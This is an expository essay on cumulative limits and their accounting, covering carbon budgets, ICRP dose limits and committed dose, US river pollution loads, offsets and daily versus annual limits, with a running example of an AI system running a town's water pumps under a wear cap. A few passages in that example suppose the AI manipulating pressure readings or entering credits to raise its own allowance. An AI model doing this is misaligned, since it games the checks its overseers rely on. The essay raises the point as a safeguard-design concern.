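Much of the lack of knowledge concerns diffuse sources such as fields, which have no pipe where an inspector could put a meter. The federal definition, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows estimates of their share that range from reasonably accurate ones to "gross allotments". A state can therefore calculate the total carefully and still know little about one of its largest parts.

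The choice of unit is another difficulty. Ohio allocates total phosphorus, although algae can use dissolved phosphorus much more readily than phosphorus bound to soil. Ohio EPA gives the dissolved part extra attention when it assesses sources. But if farmers prevented soil erosion while more dissolved phosphorus drained off their fields, total phosphorus could fall without shrinking algal blooms as much as the models predict.

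### From 1 sievert to 20 millisieverts a year

For radiation, the ICRP started with possible limits and asked what each would do to a worker who received that dose every year from age 18 to 65. The results appear in ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991):

| Dose each year | Total over a working life | Chance of dying from the radiation | Average loss of life expectancy at 18 |
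|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mSv | 0.5 Sv | 1.8% | 0.2 years |
| 20 mSv | 1.0 Sv | 3.6% | 0.5 years |
| 30 mSv | 1.4 Sv | 5.3% | 0.7 years |
| 50 mSv | 2.4 Sv | 8.6% | 1.1 years |

A worker who dies from the radiation loses about 13 years of life at any of these doses, because the dose changes the chance of death but hardly affects its timing. The last column is roughly 13 years multiplied by that chance.

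The ICRP was looking for a dose just short of unacceptable. It judged 50 mSv a year probably too high, because many people would find a chance of death above 8 per cent excessive in occupations that were mostly new and ought to set an example. It settled on about 1 sievert (1,000 mSv) over a working life. Over 47 years, that comes to about 21 mSv a year, and the ICRP recommended 20.

The choice of the second row was a judgement and does not follow from the table alone. Someone willing to accept a 5 per cent chance of death could have chosen 30 mSv, and the ICRP acknowledges that different societies might judge differently. The risk estimates behind the table also depend on judgement. The ICRP says it avoids the most pessimistic and most optimistic readings of the data and aims for figures unlikely to understate the harm.

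The ICRP reasoned from a lifetime total but decided against a lifetime limit. Regulators would have had to decide what to do with workers who reached the limit in mid-career, and how to apply it to people who work with radiation for only a few years. The annual figure avoids these problems but is stricter than the total for anyone with a short career. A worker who leaves after ten years can have received at most 200 mSv, a fifth of the lifetime dose that the ICRP considers tolerable.

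### Probability, margin or judgement

The carbon budget expresses uncertainty as a probability, so a government can see how much smaller the budget must be for a better chance of meeting the temperature limit. Raising that chance from 50 to 83 per cent shrinks the budget by 100 gigatonnes, more than two years of emissions at the current rate. But the probability covers only the uncertainties included in the calculation, and the alternative version shows how much the budget changes when more are included.

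A margin of safety can cover things that nobody has modelled, but its size may have little to do with how uncertain the estimate is. A 10 per cent margin on the 130-gigatonne budget would be 13 gigatonnes, or less than four months of emissions, whereas published budgets for 1.5 °C range from 30 to 340 gigatonnes.

Probabilities and margins don't determine how much risk people should accept. The ICRP decides this explicitly, and a government also decides it when it chooses a budget from the carbon table, even if it doesn't say so. A government that picks the 50 per cent row accepts an even chance of failure, which few engineers would accept for a bridge. The river target's designers similarly accepted a larger bloom in one year out of ten.

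### A budget that seemed to stand still

In June 2025, the annual climate update put the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C at 130 gigatonnes from the start of that year. The June 2026 edition gave the same figure from the start of 2026, although people had emitted about 42 gigatonnes in between. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) said the estimate "remained unchanged" because human-caused warming had risen less than expected. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release on the same findings, *Earth's heat imbalance reaches record high as human-caused warming hits 1.37°C*, said the budget had "shrunk" to about 130 gigatonnes.

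Most of the apparent standstill came from a change of method. Forster, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *Corrigendum to "Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024"* that the 2025 figure started from observed warming, which includes natural variation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the other annual updates start from human-caused warming. On that basis the 2025 budget was 160 gigatonnes, and it fell by 30 over the year. Starting from observed warming in both years gives 130 and then 100, also a fall of 30.

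The remaining 12 gigatonnes could come partly from rounding. Each budget is rounded to the nearest 10, so the true fall could be anywhere from 20 to 40 gigatonnes. Lowering the estimate of past warming by less than a hundredth of a degree would account for the rest. The Climate Change Tracker's explanation is therefore right about the direction of that revision, but it accounts for only a small part of the 42 gigatonnes.

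Other research groups get different numbers for the same date. The Global Carbon Project, which publishes a yearly account of emissions, puts the 1.5 °C budget at 170 gigatonnes from January 2026. The difference of 40 gigatonnes is almost a year of emissions.

Over a longer period the revisions have mostly gone the other way. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated a remaining budget of 500 gigatonnes from the start of 2020. Emissions over the next six years used about 250, which should have left 250, but the current figure is 130. Forster and colleagues attribute about 100 of the missing 120 to better models of aerosols, whose cooling will fade as countries burn less fossil fuel. Newer emission scenarios and a higher estimate of past warming account for the rest.

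### Whether to move a limit

Past emissions cannot be undone, so a revision changes only how much can still be emitted. With 250 gigatonnes left, the world could cut emissions from 42 gigatonnes a year to zero in a straight line over about twelve years. With 130 gigatonnes left, it would have about six years. The revision therefore halved the remaining time, although it reduced the original budget by only a quarter.

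People who must comply with a limit have good reasons to want it fixed. A power station lasts for decades, and its owner cannot plan around a number that changes every June. A limit that moves also gives companies a reason to argue about methods instead of cutting emissions, and an upward revision rewards those who waited. Some revisions are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. A government that tightened its policy because the budget fell from 160 to 130 would be responding to an ordinary year of emissions. If it then relaxed the policy because the budget stayed at 130, it would be responding to a change of method.

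The ICRP reviews new evidence every year, but says that frequent changes to its recommendations would only cause confusion. When it does change a limit, it lets regulators use higher limits for a time, since operators cannot rebuild existing plants immediately. It reaffirmed its dose limits in 2007, as Cool notes, although its estimate of the harm from 1 sievert had fallen from about 5 per cent to 4.2 per cent for adults.

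The argument for revising a cap is that the harm does not depend on what the law says. In 1977 the ICRP's data implied that 50 mSv a year over a working life carried a 2.9 per cent chance of death. By 1990 the estimate was 8.6 per cent, partly because the newer calculation used a longer working life. Leaving the recommended limit at 50 mSv for the sake of stability would have allowed workers to face a risk that the ICRP no longer considered tolerable.

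The damage from an outdated limit depends on whether the harm is gradual or sudden. If the world had kept the 500 gigatonne budget and spent all of it, the extra 120 gigatonnes would add about 0.05 °C of warming, which is a harmful but gradual overshoot. A pipe bursts when it reaches the end of its life, so an error of the same proportion in its cap could leave the town without water.

Scientists can update the estimate every year, while regulators change the legal limit only on set dates or when the estimate has moved by more than its usual error. Ohio reviews the Maumee plan every two years. Ohio EPA's *Maumee Watershed Nutrient TMDL Biennial Report* (2024) is one such review, and another is planned for 2026. A margin of safety can also absorb a small downward revision without anyone having to change their plans.

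### A margin and a revision for the pumps

The protection a cap of 1,000 units gives the town depends on how the engineers chose that number. If half of all pipes like these fail before 1,000 units, the town's odds are even, the same as with the 130 gigatonne budget. If the engineers instead chose a wear level that nineteen out of twenty such pipes survive, the town's pipes have a 95% chance of lasting to the cap.

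They also know that the gate's estimate of wear could be wrong by up to 10 per cent, so they hold back 100 units. The AI system may use 900 units over ten years, or 0.247 a day. If the gate records 900 units but the true wear is 10 per cent higher, the total is 990 units, which is still within the cap.

The margin mainly has to cover errors that always go in the same direction. If the gate were 10 per cent too high on some days and 10 per cent too low on others, at random, the errors would largely cancel over 3,650 days and typically leave the total wrong by less than 2 units. A faulty pressure sensor that reads low every day could hide 90 units of wear over ten years.

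After three years the engineers dig up a section of pipe and find that the network can bear only 800 units. With the same 10 per cent margin, the AI system may now use 720 in total. It has used 270, which leaves 450 for the remaining seven years, or 0.176 a day. The cap falls by 20 per cent but the daily allowance falls by 29 per cent, because the whole cut has to come from the remaining seven years.

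If the engineers had waited until the end of year eight, the AI system would have used 720 units, leaving nothing for the last two years. The town would have to use up its margin, replace pipes or ration water. An early inspection is worth paying for even if the results are bad.

The town can also phase in a reduction, as the ICRP allows for existing plants. Keeping the old allowance for another 90 days while operators adjust the pumps would use about 6 units more than switching at once, and would lower the allowance for the rest of the ten years by only 1.5 per cent. In year eight, the town would not have enough units left for the same delay.

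The inspection may also show how accurate the gate is. If its record of the first three years is within 3 per cent of the true wear, the engineers can shrink the margin from 80 units to 24. The AI system then has 506 units left, or 0.198 a day. A margin that covers lack of knowledge should shrink as knowledge improves, which is possible only if the engineers have kept it separate from the rest of the cap.

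Suppose the inspection had instead found that the pipes could bear 1,200 units. The same arithmetic would raise the allowance to 0.317 a day. If the engineers applied the increase at once and a later inspection showed the finding was wrong, the extra wear would be permanent. To reduce this risk, they could apply reductions immediately and increases only after a second inspection confirms them. Under this rule, the pumps may run more gently than necessary, which would be less convenient for the town and perhaps use more electricity.

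The AI system should have no influence over the revision. If the engineers estimated the pipes' remaining life from pressure readings, a system that chose when and where to pump could affect those readings, and favourable readings would increase its allowance. Digging up a section of pipe that the engineers choose themselves is slower and more expensive, but the AI system cannot manipulate the result.

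## What is charged to the account, when and to whom

A cap protects the town's pipes only if somebody keeps count of the wear. That running record, the *ledger*, shows how much of the cap is gone and how much remains. Whoever sets one up has to choose a unit, a way of measuring it, the moment at which a charge appears, and the person or organisation that answers for it. Regulators have made these choices differently for carbon dioxide, rivers and radiation:

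| | Unit | Meter | Moment of charging | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, in national inventories | Tonne | Mostly fuel use multiplied by an emission factor | The year of emission | The country where the fuel burns |
| River pollution | Mass per day, season or year | Flow times concentration at a pipe, models for fields | When the pollutant reaches the water | The holder of a pipe's permit, and often nobody for a field |
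| Radiation at work | Millisievert | A badge, plus tests for radioactive material in the body | The year of exposure or intake | The employer, for each worker's own account |

Harm can go uncounted if any of these choices leaves a gap. For example, no country's total includes emissions from international flights and shipping, because national inventories list the fuel for these journeys separately. The journeys produce roughly 3 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, which uses up part of the global budget.

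Inventories charge the carbon in wood fuel to the land sector of the country where the tree is cut, at the time of cutting, so the power station that later burns the wood reports none. This avoids counting the same carbon twice. But if the exporting country measures its forests badly or has no limit on their emissions, nobody has to surrender an allowance for the wood.

### A dose charged fifty years ahead

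A radiation badge measures radiation from outside the body, but radioactive material that a worker inhales or swallows can irradiate organs for decades. ICRP therefore uses the *committed dose*, the total dose that the material will deliver over the 50 years after intake for adults, or up to age 70 for children. The whole amount counts toward the limit for the year of intake.

A worker's total for the year is then

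E ≈ Hp(10) + E(50)

where Hp(10) is the badge reading, which estimates the dose 10 millimetres deep in tissue, and E(50) is the committed dose from everything the worker took in that year. To find E(50), specialists measure the radioactivity in the body, or in urine or faeces, and use a model of how the body absorbs and excretes the substance to work back to the intake. They then multiply the intake by a published dose per unit.

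US rules also convert the dose limits into an annual limit on intake for each radioactive substance. The Code of Federal Regulations defines this as the smaller of the intake that commits 50 mSv to the whole body and the intake that commits 500 mSv to any one organ. For one class of plutonium-239 compounds, NRC's *Plutonium-239* gives 0.01 microcuries for the whole body and 0.006 microcuries for the surfaces of the bones, so the bone figure is the legal limit. (The curie measures a substance's rate of radioactive decay.)

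Suppose a worker inhales 0.002 microcuries, which is about 32 billionths of a gram. The committed dose to the whole body is

0.002 / 0.01 × 50 mSv = 10 mSv

and the committed dose to the bone surfaces is 0.002 / 0.006 × 500 ≈ 167 mSv. If the worker's badge has recorded 15 mSv this year, the total is 25 mSv, half the US limit. The plutonium will deliver its 10 mSv slowly, at about 0.2 mSv a year if the dose is spread evenly over the 50 years. Next year's account still starts at zero, because this year's has already paid for all of it.

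Without this rule, an employer could stay within the annual limit while committing a worker to a much larger dose. An accident that put 0.1 microcuries of plutonium into a worker's lungs would commit them to 500 mSv. If the employer counted only the dose received each year, it would record about 10 mSv for the first year, a fifth of the limit. The worker would receive the other 490 mSv over the next 49 years, and the employer could not stop it, although doctors can use drugs to speed up the removal of some of the plutonium.

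Smaller intakes could build up in the same way. A worker who inhaled the legal limit of 0.006 microcuries every year for forty years would incur a committed dose of 30 mSv a year, or 1,200 mSv in all. If the dose were charged in the year the body received it, the account would show 0.6 mSv in the first year and 24 mSv in the fortieth, well within the annual limit of 50 mSv. By retirement the worker would have received 492 mSv. The remaining 708 mSv would come afterwards, when the worker had no employer and no occupational limit applied.

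Charging the whole dose at intake counts it while somebody can still prevent it, for example by improving the ventilation or refusing the job. Federal standards for nuclear waste repositories use the same method. The Code of Federal Regulations describes the dose from material in the body as "spread out in time", so the standards add it up over 50 years.

The method overstates some doses. Harrison, Balonov and colleagues (2021), in *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection*, acknowledge that it errs on the side of caution for substances that stay in the body for a long time. A worker of 60 who inhales plutonium is charged the same 50-year dose as a worker of 20, though few people live to 110. The method makes little difference for many other substances, such as iodine-131, which halves every eight days and delivers nearly all its dose within three months.

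Entries in the dose record are also less certain than they appear. They give the dose that a standard reference person would have received, and regulators treat that figure as exact when they check it against the limit. If scientists later improve the dose models, ICRP does not generally recommend recalculating old entries. This keeps the record stable, but a worker's recorded past doses may stay too low.

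Carbon accounts have no equivalent of the committed dose. A one-gigawatt coal power station emits about 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and may emit 200 million tonnes over forty years, but none of this is entered in the account when the station opens. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that existing fossil-fuel equipment would emit about 660 gigatonnes from 2018 until the end of its life if owners kept running it as usual. Even without the emissions from 2018 and 2019, that was more than the 500 gigatonnes in the 2021 budget for 1.5 °C.

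The case for charging a power station's future emissions in advance is weaker than the case for doing so with plutonium, because the station's owner can close it early. A full charge at the start would also remove much of the reason to close early, unless the owner got the unused part back. But leaving future emissions out of the ledger altogether makes a budget look much less committed than it is.

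### Dose records that follow the worker

A person's risk depends on the total dose, whichever employer caused it. So the ICRP's dose limits apply to the total that one individual receives from all regulated sources, according to ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*. This total excludes the doses people receive as patients. A hospital scan may give a nuclear worker 10 mSv, as much as the plutonium in the example, without using any of the worker's occupational allowance.

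Many workers move between nuclear plants during the year, following scheduled shutdowns. If each plant started a new account, a worker could receive 50 mSv at each. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of prior occupational dose* requires a new employer to determine the dose the worker has already received in the current year, if the job is likely to need monitoring. The employer may rely on a signed statement from the worker or the last employer. For the cumulative record, it may accept a form signed by the worker and countersigned by the last employer.

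Missing records reduce what the worker may receive. For each quarter in which the worker may have had exposure but no record is available, the new employer must assume that 12.5 mSv of the year's allowance is gone. Take a worker who starts a new job in July, with a recorded 18 mSv from January to March and no record from April to June. The new employer may allow

50 − 18 − 12.5 = 19.5 mSv

for the rest of the year. Losing a record therefore usually costs the worker something, which gives everyone a reason to keep it. But 12.5 mSv is only a quarter of the annual limit, and a worker can legally receive more than that in three months. If the true dose for the missing quarter was 30 mSv, the lost record adds 17.5 mSv to what the worker may still receive.

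When it wrote these rules, the NRC considered a dose history that workers would carry with them. It noted that Japan and other countries had used such a "passport" successfully, but it can regulate only the companies it licenses, not individual workers. So employers must keep the record and pass it on. The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons sites, has its sites report each person's dose to one central database, according to ORISE's *2024 Summary*, and the total includes committed dose.

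For ordinary work, the US rules require a new employer to count only the dose a worker has received since January. Before a planned special exposure, the employer must also add up all earlier special exposures and every dose above the limits in the worker's lifetime. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the NRC's proposed rule would let employers use unused dose from an earlier year to cover an excess. Employers who used that option would need records from more than one year.

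### Dividing a river among its sources

Each worker has a separate dose account, whereas everyone who pollutes a river draws on the same capacity. Polluters' shares of that capacity differ in legal force, as *Anacostia Riverkeeper, Inc. v. Wheeler*, a 2021 case note in the *Tulane Environmental Law Journal*, explains. Pipes and other point sources get a *wasteload allocation*, and diffuse sources such as fields get a *load allocation*. The plan is not enforceable on its own, but permits for discharging through a pipe must be consistent with its wasteload allocation, and a company that breaks its permit can face fines.

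Most farm run-off needs no federal permit. The Clean Water Act's definition of a point source excludes rainwater running off fields and water returning from irrigation, although large animal-feeding operations do need permits. States can pay farmers to plant trees along streams or grow cover crops in winter, and they can pass their own laws. But if farmers do less than the plan assumes, EPA cannot enforce the federal load allocation against them.

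#### The Chesapeake Bay plan

The largest of these plans covers the Chesapeake Bay, on the US Atlantic coast. Its rivers drain about 166,000 square kilometres in six states and the District of Columbia. Nitrogen and phosphorus from farms, cities and sewage feed algae in the bay, and as the algae decay, they use up the oxygen that fish and crabs need.

In December 2010 EPA limited the yearly loads entering the Chesapeake Bay to about 84,000 tonnes of nitrogen, 5,700 tonnes of phosphorus and 2.9 million tonnes of sediment. These were cuts of 25, 24 and 20 per cent from 2009. Pennsylvania received the largest nitrogen share, about 33,500 tonnes, followed by Virginia with 24,200 and Maryland with 17,700. EPA took responsibility for a further 7,100 tonnes of nitrogen that falls from the air onto the tidal waters, which it expected to control through air pollution rules. The states had to have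 measures in place for 60 per cent of the cuts by 2017 and for all of them by 2025.

Farm groups challenged the plan in court, arguing that a "total" load had to be a single number, so EPA could not also divide it among sources and set deadlines. In 2015 a federal appeals court found the word ambiguous and deferred to EPA's reading of it. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference to agencies in 2024, but said earlier rulings based on it would remain in force.

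Sewage works met their share of the cuts by 2016, almost ten years before the 2025 deadline. They had permits with numerical limits, and they or their governments paid for new equipment. Most of the remaining cuts had to come from farms. By 2023 the states had put in place measures that the programme's computer model estimated would deliver 57 per cent of the nitrogen cut, 67 per cent of the phosphorus cut and all of the sediment cut. The states missed the deadline for nitrogen, and Pennsylvania had the most left to do. Several neighbouring states had sued EPA in 2020 for not pressing Pennsylvania harder, and under a 2023 settlement EPA agreed to increase its oversight there.

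Even the 57 per cent is an estimate of what the measures should eventually achieve. When a farmer plants trees by a stream, the programme records the planting and the model converts it into kilograms of nitrogen. In 2023 the programme's scientific advisers reported that measured water quality had improved less than the models suggested, and that existing schemes for diffuse pollution would not be enough to meet the targets.

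Delay explains part of the difference. Much of the nitrogen travels through groundwater and may take ten years or more to reach a stream. In the model, a new measure counts for its full long-term effect at once, while nitrogen from fertiliser that farmers spread years ago is still arriving. Under committed dose, future harm is recorded on the day of the intake that causes it. The Bay programme records future benefit at once, but harm only when the nitrogen arrives.

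The 2010 plan did not make anyone responsible for the extra pollution that now passes the Conowingo Dam, on the Susquehanna River. It assumed that the reservoir behind the dam would keep trapping nutrients and sediment before they reached the Bay, as it had for decades, but the reservoir filled up. The partners estimated that the states upstream would have to cut another 2,700 tonnes of nitrogen a year to compensate. They wrote a separate plan for these cuts but did not find the money to carry it out.

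On 2 December 2025 the governors of the six states, the mayor of Washington, EPA and the commission that represents the state legislatures adopted a revised Chesapeake Bay agreement. It moves the main target date to 2040, and the partners intend to recalculate the states' shares with a newer model before then. The agreement is voluntary and does not repeal the 2010 loads, which remain the legal basis for permits until EPA changes them.

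### Limiting a result and limiting each contributor

Regulators could try to avoid dividing a load among dischargers by making each one responsible for the state of the river. On 4 March 2025, the US Supreme Court ruled five to four in *City and County of San Francisco v. EPA* that federal discharge permits may not do this.

The case concerned a San Francisco treatment plant that discharges into the Pacific. The city's sewers carry both sewage and rainwater and can overflow in heavy storms. The plant's permit set specific requirements and also prohibited any discharge that contributed to a violation of water quality standards. The city could therefore meet every specific requirement and still violate its permit if the ocean was too polluted.

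Justice Alito's majority opinion called such terms "end-result" requirements. It held that deciding what a discharger must do to protect the water is EPA's job, and that the Clean Water Act gives the agency the means to do it. Before 1972, US law let officials start from polluted water and work back to whoever was responsible. The majority read the 1972 Act as a deliberate move away from that approach, partly because it was hard to establish who had caused what when several parties discharged into the same water. The Act also protects dischargers who comply with their permits, and the majority thought this protection would mean little if compliance depended on the water's quality.

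After the ruling, EPA can still require particular practices or equipment, because the majority rejected the city's wider argument that permits may contain only limits on the discharge itself. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters on the main question, argued that the Act covers the disputed terms because it allows "any more stringent limitation" needed to meet water quality standards. She also warned that EPA might take longer to issue permits, or refuse them, when it lacks the information to write specific limits.

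Suppose a river can take 100 kilograms of a pollutant a day, and a state allocates 30 kilograms to each of two treatment works and 40 to farms. The treatment works discharge only their shares, but the farms contribute 70, so the river receives 130. Both treatment works would be in violation under end-result terms. Under individual limits, every permit-holder would comply, although the river would still receive 30 kilograms a day more than it can take.

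The state can then reduce each plant's limit to 15 kilograms, which brings the total back to 100, but only when it next issues permits, and at the plants' expense. If the farms contributed more than 100 kilograms, no limit on the plants would bring the total down to 100. After the San Francisco ruling, dischargers can know in advance what they have to do, but the public bears more of the risk that EPA or the state has divided the load wrongly.

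An outcome limit reveals contributions that nobody predicted and errors in how the total was divided, which individual limits cannot do. But it gives each contributor little to act on, since one plant cannot see what the others are doing or control the weather. If the river fails its standard while every contributor stays within its own limit, regulators need to correct the shares.

### Offsets as credits

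Some ledgers also record credits. With an *offset*, a company pays somebody outside the cap to reduce emissions, and subtracts that reduction from its own charge. Unlike removing carbon from the air later to repay an excess, most offsets pay for emissions that supposedly did not happen. Their size depends on a *baseline*, an estimate of what would have happened without the payment:

credit = baseline emissions − actual emissions

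Nobody can observe the baseline. If a forest project claims that loggers would have cleared 1,000 hectares without its protection, and they clear 200, it earns credits for 800. If they would have cleared only 400, just a quarter of those credits are real. The seller earns more from a high baseline and the buyer gets cheaper credits, so neither has much reason to correct one that is too high.

Probst and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2024) made the broadest recent estimate of how many carbon credits represent real emission reductions. They combined studies of 2,346 credited projects with studies of similar measures that had not earned credits. The projects had earned almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all credits issued up to then. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent. They estimated that less than 16 per cent of the projects' credits represented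 real reductions.

The share of credits that represented real emission reductions varied widely by type of project. It was about 68 per cent for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas from refrigerant factories, 25 per cent for avoided deforestation and 11 per cent for cleaner cooking stoves. For Chinese wind farms and changes in the management of US forests, the researchers found no statistically significant reduction. Their sample covers a minority of credits, mostly from projects that used older methods, so newer credits could be better, but they would have to be very much better for each to represent a full tonne.

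If a share f of the credits is real and companies use C credits, actual emissions exceed the cap by (1 − f) × C. If 16 per cent are real, every million credits used adds 840,000 tonnes above the cap, although the ledger balances. To make up for that, a buyer would need about six credits for every tonne. Some US states apply such a ratio to rivers and require a new discharger to pay for two kilograms of reductions on farms for each kilogram it adds. A ratio of two is enough if at least half the reductions are real.

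The worst credits are usually the cheapest to produce, so if buyers choose by price, the credits they use will be worse than the average the regulator assumed when setting the ratio. Radiation rules avoid this problem by allowing no offsets between people, because reducing one worker's dose does not reduce another's cancer risk.

### An account for the pipes

The dose records suggest that the pump ledger should be tied to the pipes rather than to the AI system. If the town replaces the AI system with a new version in year four, the pipes are as worn as they were the day before, so the account has to carry over. If a computer failure destroys thirty days of records, the engineers can charge 30 units, the most that the gate could have approved. Unlike a charge under the US rule for missing dose records, this one can't be too low, provided the gate was working.

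An action is harder to account for when its wear comes later. On day 200 the AI system proposes to reverse the flow in an old iron main overnight, to save electricity. The reversal causes only 0.1 units of wear that night, but it strips off the mineral layer that protects the metal. The bare iron then corrodes, adding 0.05 units a day. If the gate counts only the first night's wear, it approves the schedule, and the corrosion uses up 182.5 units over the following ten years.

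Under the committed-dose method, the engineers charge the action on the day it happens:

0.1 + 0.05 × 3,650 = 182.6 units

That is about a fifth of the 900 units the AI system may use over the ten years. It is also far above the gate's limit of 1 unit a day, so the gate blocks the schedule unless the engineers decide the saving is worth the wear.

The engineers also have to choose how far ahead to count the damage. If they stopped at the end of the ten-year rule, the same reversal on day 3,600 would be charged only 0.1 + 0.05 × 50 = 2.6 units. The charge for the same damage would shrink as the end approached, and the town would be left with corroding pipes while the account showed no problem. Counting ten years from the action gives 182.6 units on either day, just as the 50-year period applies to a worker of any age.

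Once the corrosion is on the ledger, the engineers must leave it out of later daily wear, or they will count it twice. If they reline the main 100 days after the reversal, they will prevent 3,550 days of corrosion and can return 177.5 units to the account. Since that is a credit, it should be entered only after they have inspected the new lining, and the AI system should not be able to enter it.

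## Time windows and limits on peaks

A cumulative cap doesn't restrict when the flows occur, so regulators who worry about peaks add limits over shorter periods. The length of those periods is often disputed. In the United States, a federal appeals court had to decide whether an annual pollution limit could count as a "daily" load.

### Storms on the Anacostia

Nearly all the pollution that Washington, D.C., adds to the Anacostia River arrives with rain. In the city's older districts, sewage and rainwater share the same pipes, which overflow in heavy rain. At least 5.7 billion litres of the mixture enter the river each year and use up its oxygen.

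Fox (2005), in *Initial Opening Brief of Plaintiff-Appellant Friends of the Earth*, quoted the city's health department on a fish kill in 1999. About an inch of rain in late May pushed oxygen down to levels that can kill fish, and it stayed below the legal standard until 12 June. Another 1.3 inches of rain then reduced oxygen almost to zero and killed between 5,000 and 7,000 fish. The department called the event typical of the river's problems in wet weather.

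In December 2001 EPA approved an annual limit on oxygen-depleting pollution entering the river. Three months later it set a seasonal limit, for April to October, on the suspended particles that make the water murky. Neither plan set a daily limit. Fox, who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth, argued that limits over such long periods allow large short peaks. The city's standards required at least 5 milligrams of oxygen per litre every day, with separate hourly minimums. A river with 7 milligrams on 360 days and none on the other five would average 6.9 over the year, but the five days without oxygen would kill its fish.

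In its defence, EPA argued that some pollutants do their harm slowly. Waste that enters the river today uses up oxygen at a rate that depends on temperature, sunlight and tides, so it may do no harm until later. Suspended particles harm underwater plants by blocking light, but one murky day matters little if the water is clear over the growing season as a whole.

The 1999 fish kill gives each side some support. Oxygen stayed low for about two weeks after the first storm, so pollution from one day did affect later ones, as EPA said. But the fish died within weeks of that storm, and lower pollution in the autumn could not have brought them back. A limit over a few weeks would have suited that harm better than one over a day or a year.

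### "Daily means daily"

In *Friends of the Earth v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit based its decision on the wording of the Clean Water Act, which tells states to establish a "total maximum daily load". Judge David Tatel wrote, "Daily means daily, nothing else." EPA had argued that "daily" should be read in light of the Act's requirement that a load be low enough to meet water quality standards. Tatel answered that a load has to satisfy both conditions. They can never conflict, because a state can always lower the daily load, to zero if necessary.

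The court left open whether daily limits were the best policy for slow-acting pollutants, and told EPA to take its objections to Congress or change its own 1978 decision that all pollutants are suitable for daily loads. The city's water authority, which runs the sewers, warned that daily limits would force it to build separate pipes for sewage and rainwater at prohibitive cost. The judges found no evidence that the limits would have to be so low that every storm breached them.

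Another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, had read the same words the opposite way in 2001. In *NRDC v. Muszynski*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged annual phosphorus limits for reservoirs in New York. The judges held that the phrase could cover periods other than a day, and thought it absurd to require daily limits for pollutants that a different period would control better. They still sent the limits back to EPA because the agency had not explained why a year was the right period for phosphorus.

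The two courts disagree about the law, but each result suits the water involved fairly well. Phosphorus can build up in a reservoir over months, so a single day's peak matters little there. Oxygen in a river can collapse in days, so short peaks matter more. The seasonal limit on murky water in the Anacostia is harder to fault scientifically, and the court rejected it only because of the word "daily".

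The city's water authority asked the US Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. In *District of Columbia Water and Sewer Auth. v. Friends of the Earth* (2006), Clement, Wooldridge and Bryson, writing for the federal government, thought the ruling was wrong but advised the justices not to take the case. They argued that the ruling bound only the District of Columbia and that EPA had already found a way to work within it. The Court let the ruling stand in January 2007 (Friends of the Earth, 2008). The two appeals courts remain split, though a court deciding the question today could no longer simply defer to EPA's reading.

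EPA responded to the ruling with *Establishing TMDL "Daily" Loads in Light of the Decision* (Grumbles, 2006), which recommended that every future plan include daily limits, and also monthly, seasonal or annual limits where these help to meet the standard. Daily limits may vary with the season or the river's flow, so a state can set a lower one for dry summers.

Grumbles, then an assistant administrator at EPA, also told officials that discharge permits did not have to use the daily figure. Federal rules allow weekly and monthly averages for public sewage works, and other periods where those are impracticable. A river can therefore have a maximum daily load while the enforceable limit on its largest polluter is a monthly average. Because of this flexibility, the ruling probably affected the river less than its wording suggests.

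### From an average to a daily maximum

Many plans start with a total for a month or a season, which states then have to convert to a daily limit. EPA's *Options for Expressing Daily Loads in TMDLs* (2007), a draft guide, gives the example of a river that meets its standard if no more than 30 kilograms of a pollutant enter it in June, an average of 1 kilogram a day. But if 1 kilogram were also the daily maximum, the load would exceed it on every rainy day, even if the June total stayed within 30 kilograms.

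In EPA's example, a river model shows that daily loads range from 0.1 to 10 kilograms in a June that meets the monthly limit of 30 kilograms. The daily maximum can then be 10 kilograms, provided that the plan also keeps the monthly limit. Without that limit, polluters could discharge 10 kilograms every day and reach 300 for the month.

EPA advises against using the highest value in the data, which may be a freak. It suggests a high percentile instead, such as the 95th or 99th, so that only one day in twenty or one in a hundred would exceed the maximum. If there are too few daily data, states can use a statistical method that EPA published in 1991. It assumes that daily loads follow a lognormal distribution, in which most days are modest and a few are very large:

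daily maximum = average × exp(z × σ − σ² / 2), where σ² = ln(1 + CV²)

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the daily loads divided by their average, and z is 2.326 for the 99th percentile. For a CV of 0.6, σ² is 0.307 and σ is 0.555, which gives

1 kg × exp(2.326 × 0.555 − 0.154) ≈ 3.1 kg

For a storm-driven river with a CV of 2, the same formula gives 8.6 kilograms. For a factory that discharges almost the same amount every day, with a CV of 0.1, it gives 1.3 kilograms.

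The formula therefore permits a higher peak for a more erratic discharge, because it estimates how large a day's load is likely to be when the average is on target, not how large a load the fish can survive. A state can use the result as a warning that the monthly total is at risk of being exceeded. To protect the river from a single bad day, it has to work back from the harm to a limit, as it does for a dry summer.

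This difference led to another lawsuit over the Anacostia. The District had limited *E. coli*, bacteria that indicate sewage, with an annual load and a set of daily figures. EPA treated the daily figures as warning levels that polluters might sometimes exceed. In 2019 a federal district court ruled that a daily maximum has to be a fixed ceiling. The case note *Anacostia Riverkeeper, Inc. v. Wheeler* describes the judge's comparison with a family that budgets $500 a month for groceries and limits itself to $30 a day. Spending $30 every day would exceed the monthly budget, since it would come to about $900, but the daily limit keeps the family from spending too much on one dinner.

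EPA had argued that the monthly budget already implies a daily maximum, which is whatever is left after the previous 29 days of spending. The arithmetic is correct, but after a month of low spending, that maximum is almost the full $500.

The District's bacteria standard also shows how an average can hide one very high sample. It required the geometric mean of five samples taken over thirty days to stay at or below 126 bacteria per 100 millilitres. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five results multiplied together. Four samples of 50 and one of 5,000 have a geometric mean of 125.6, which passes. The standard has a separate limit for single samples, which can catch the sample of 5,000.

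### Five fixed years or any five years

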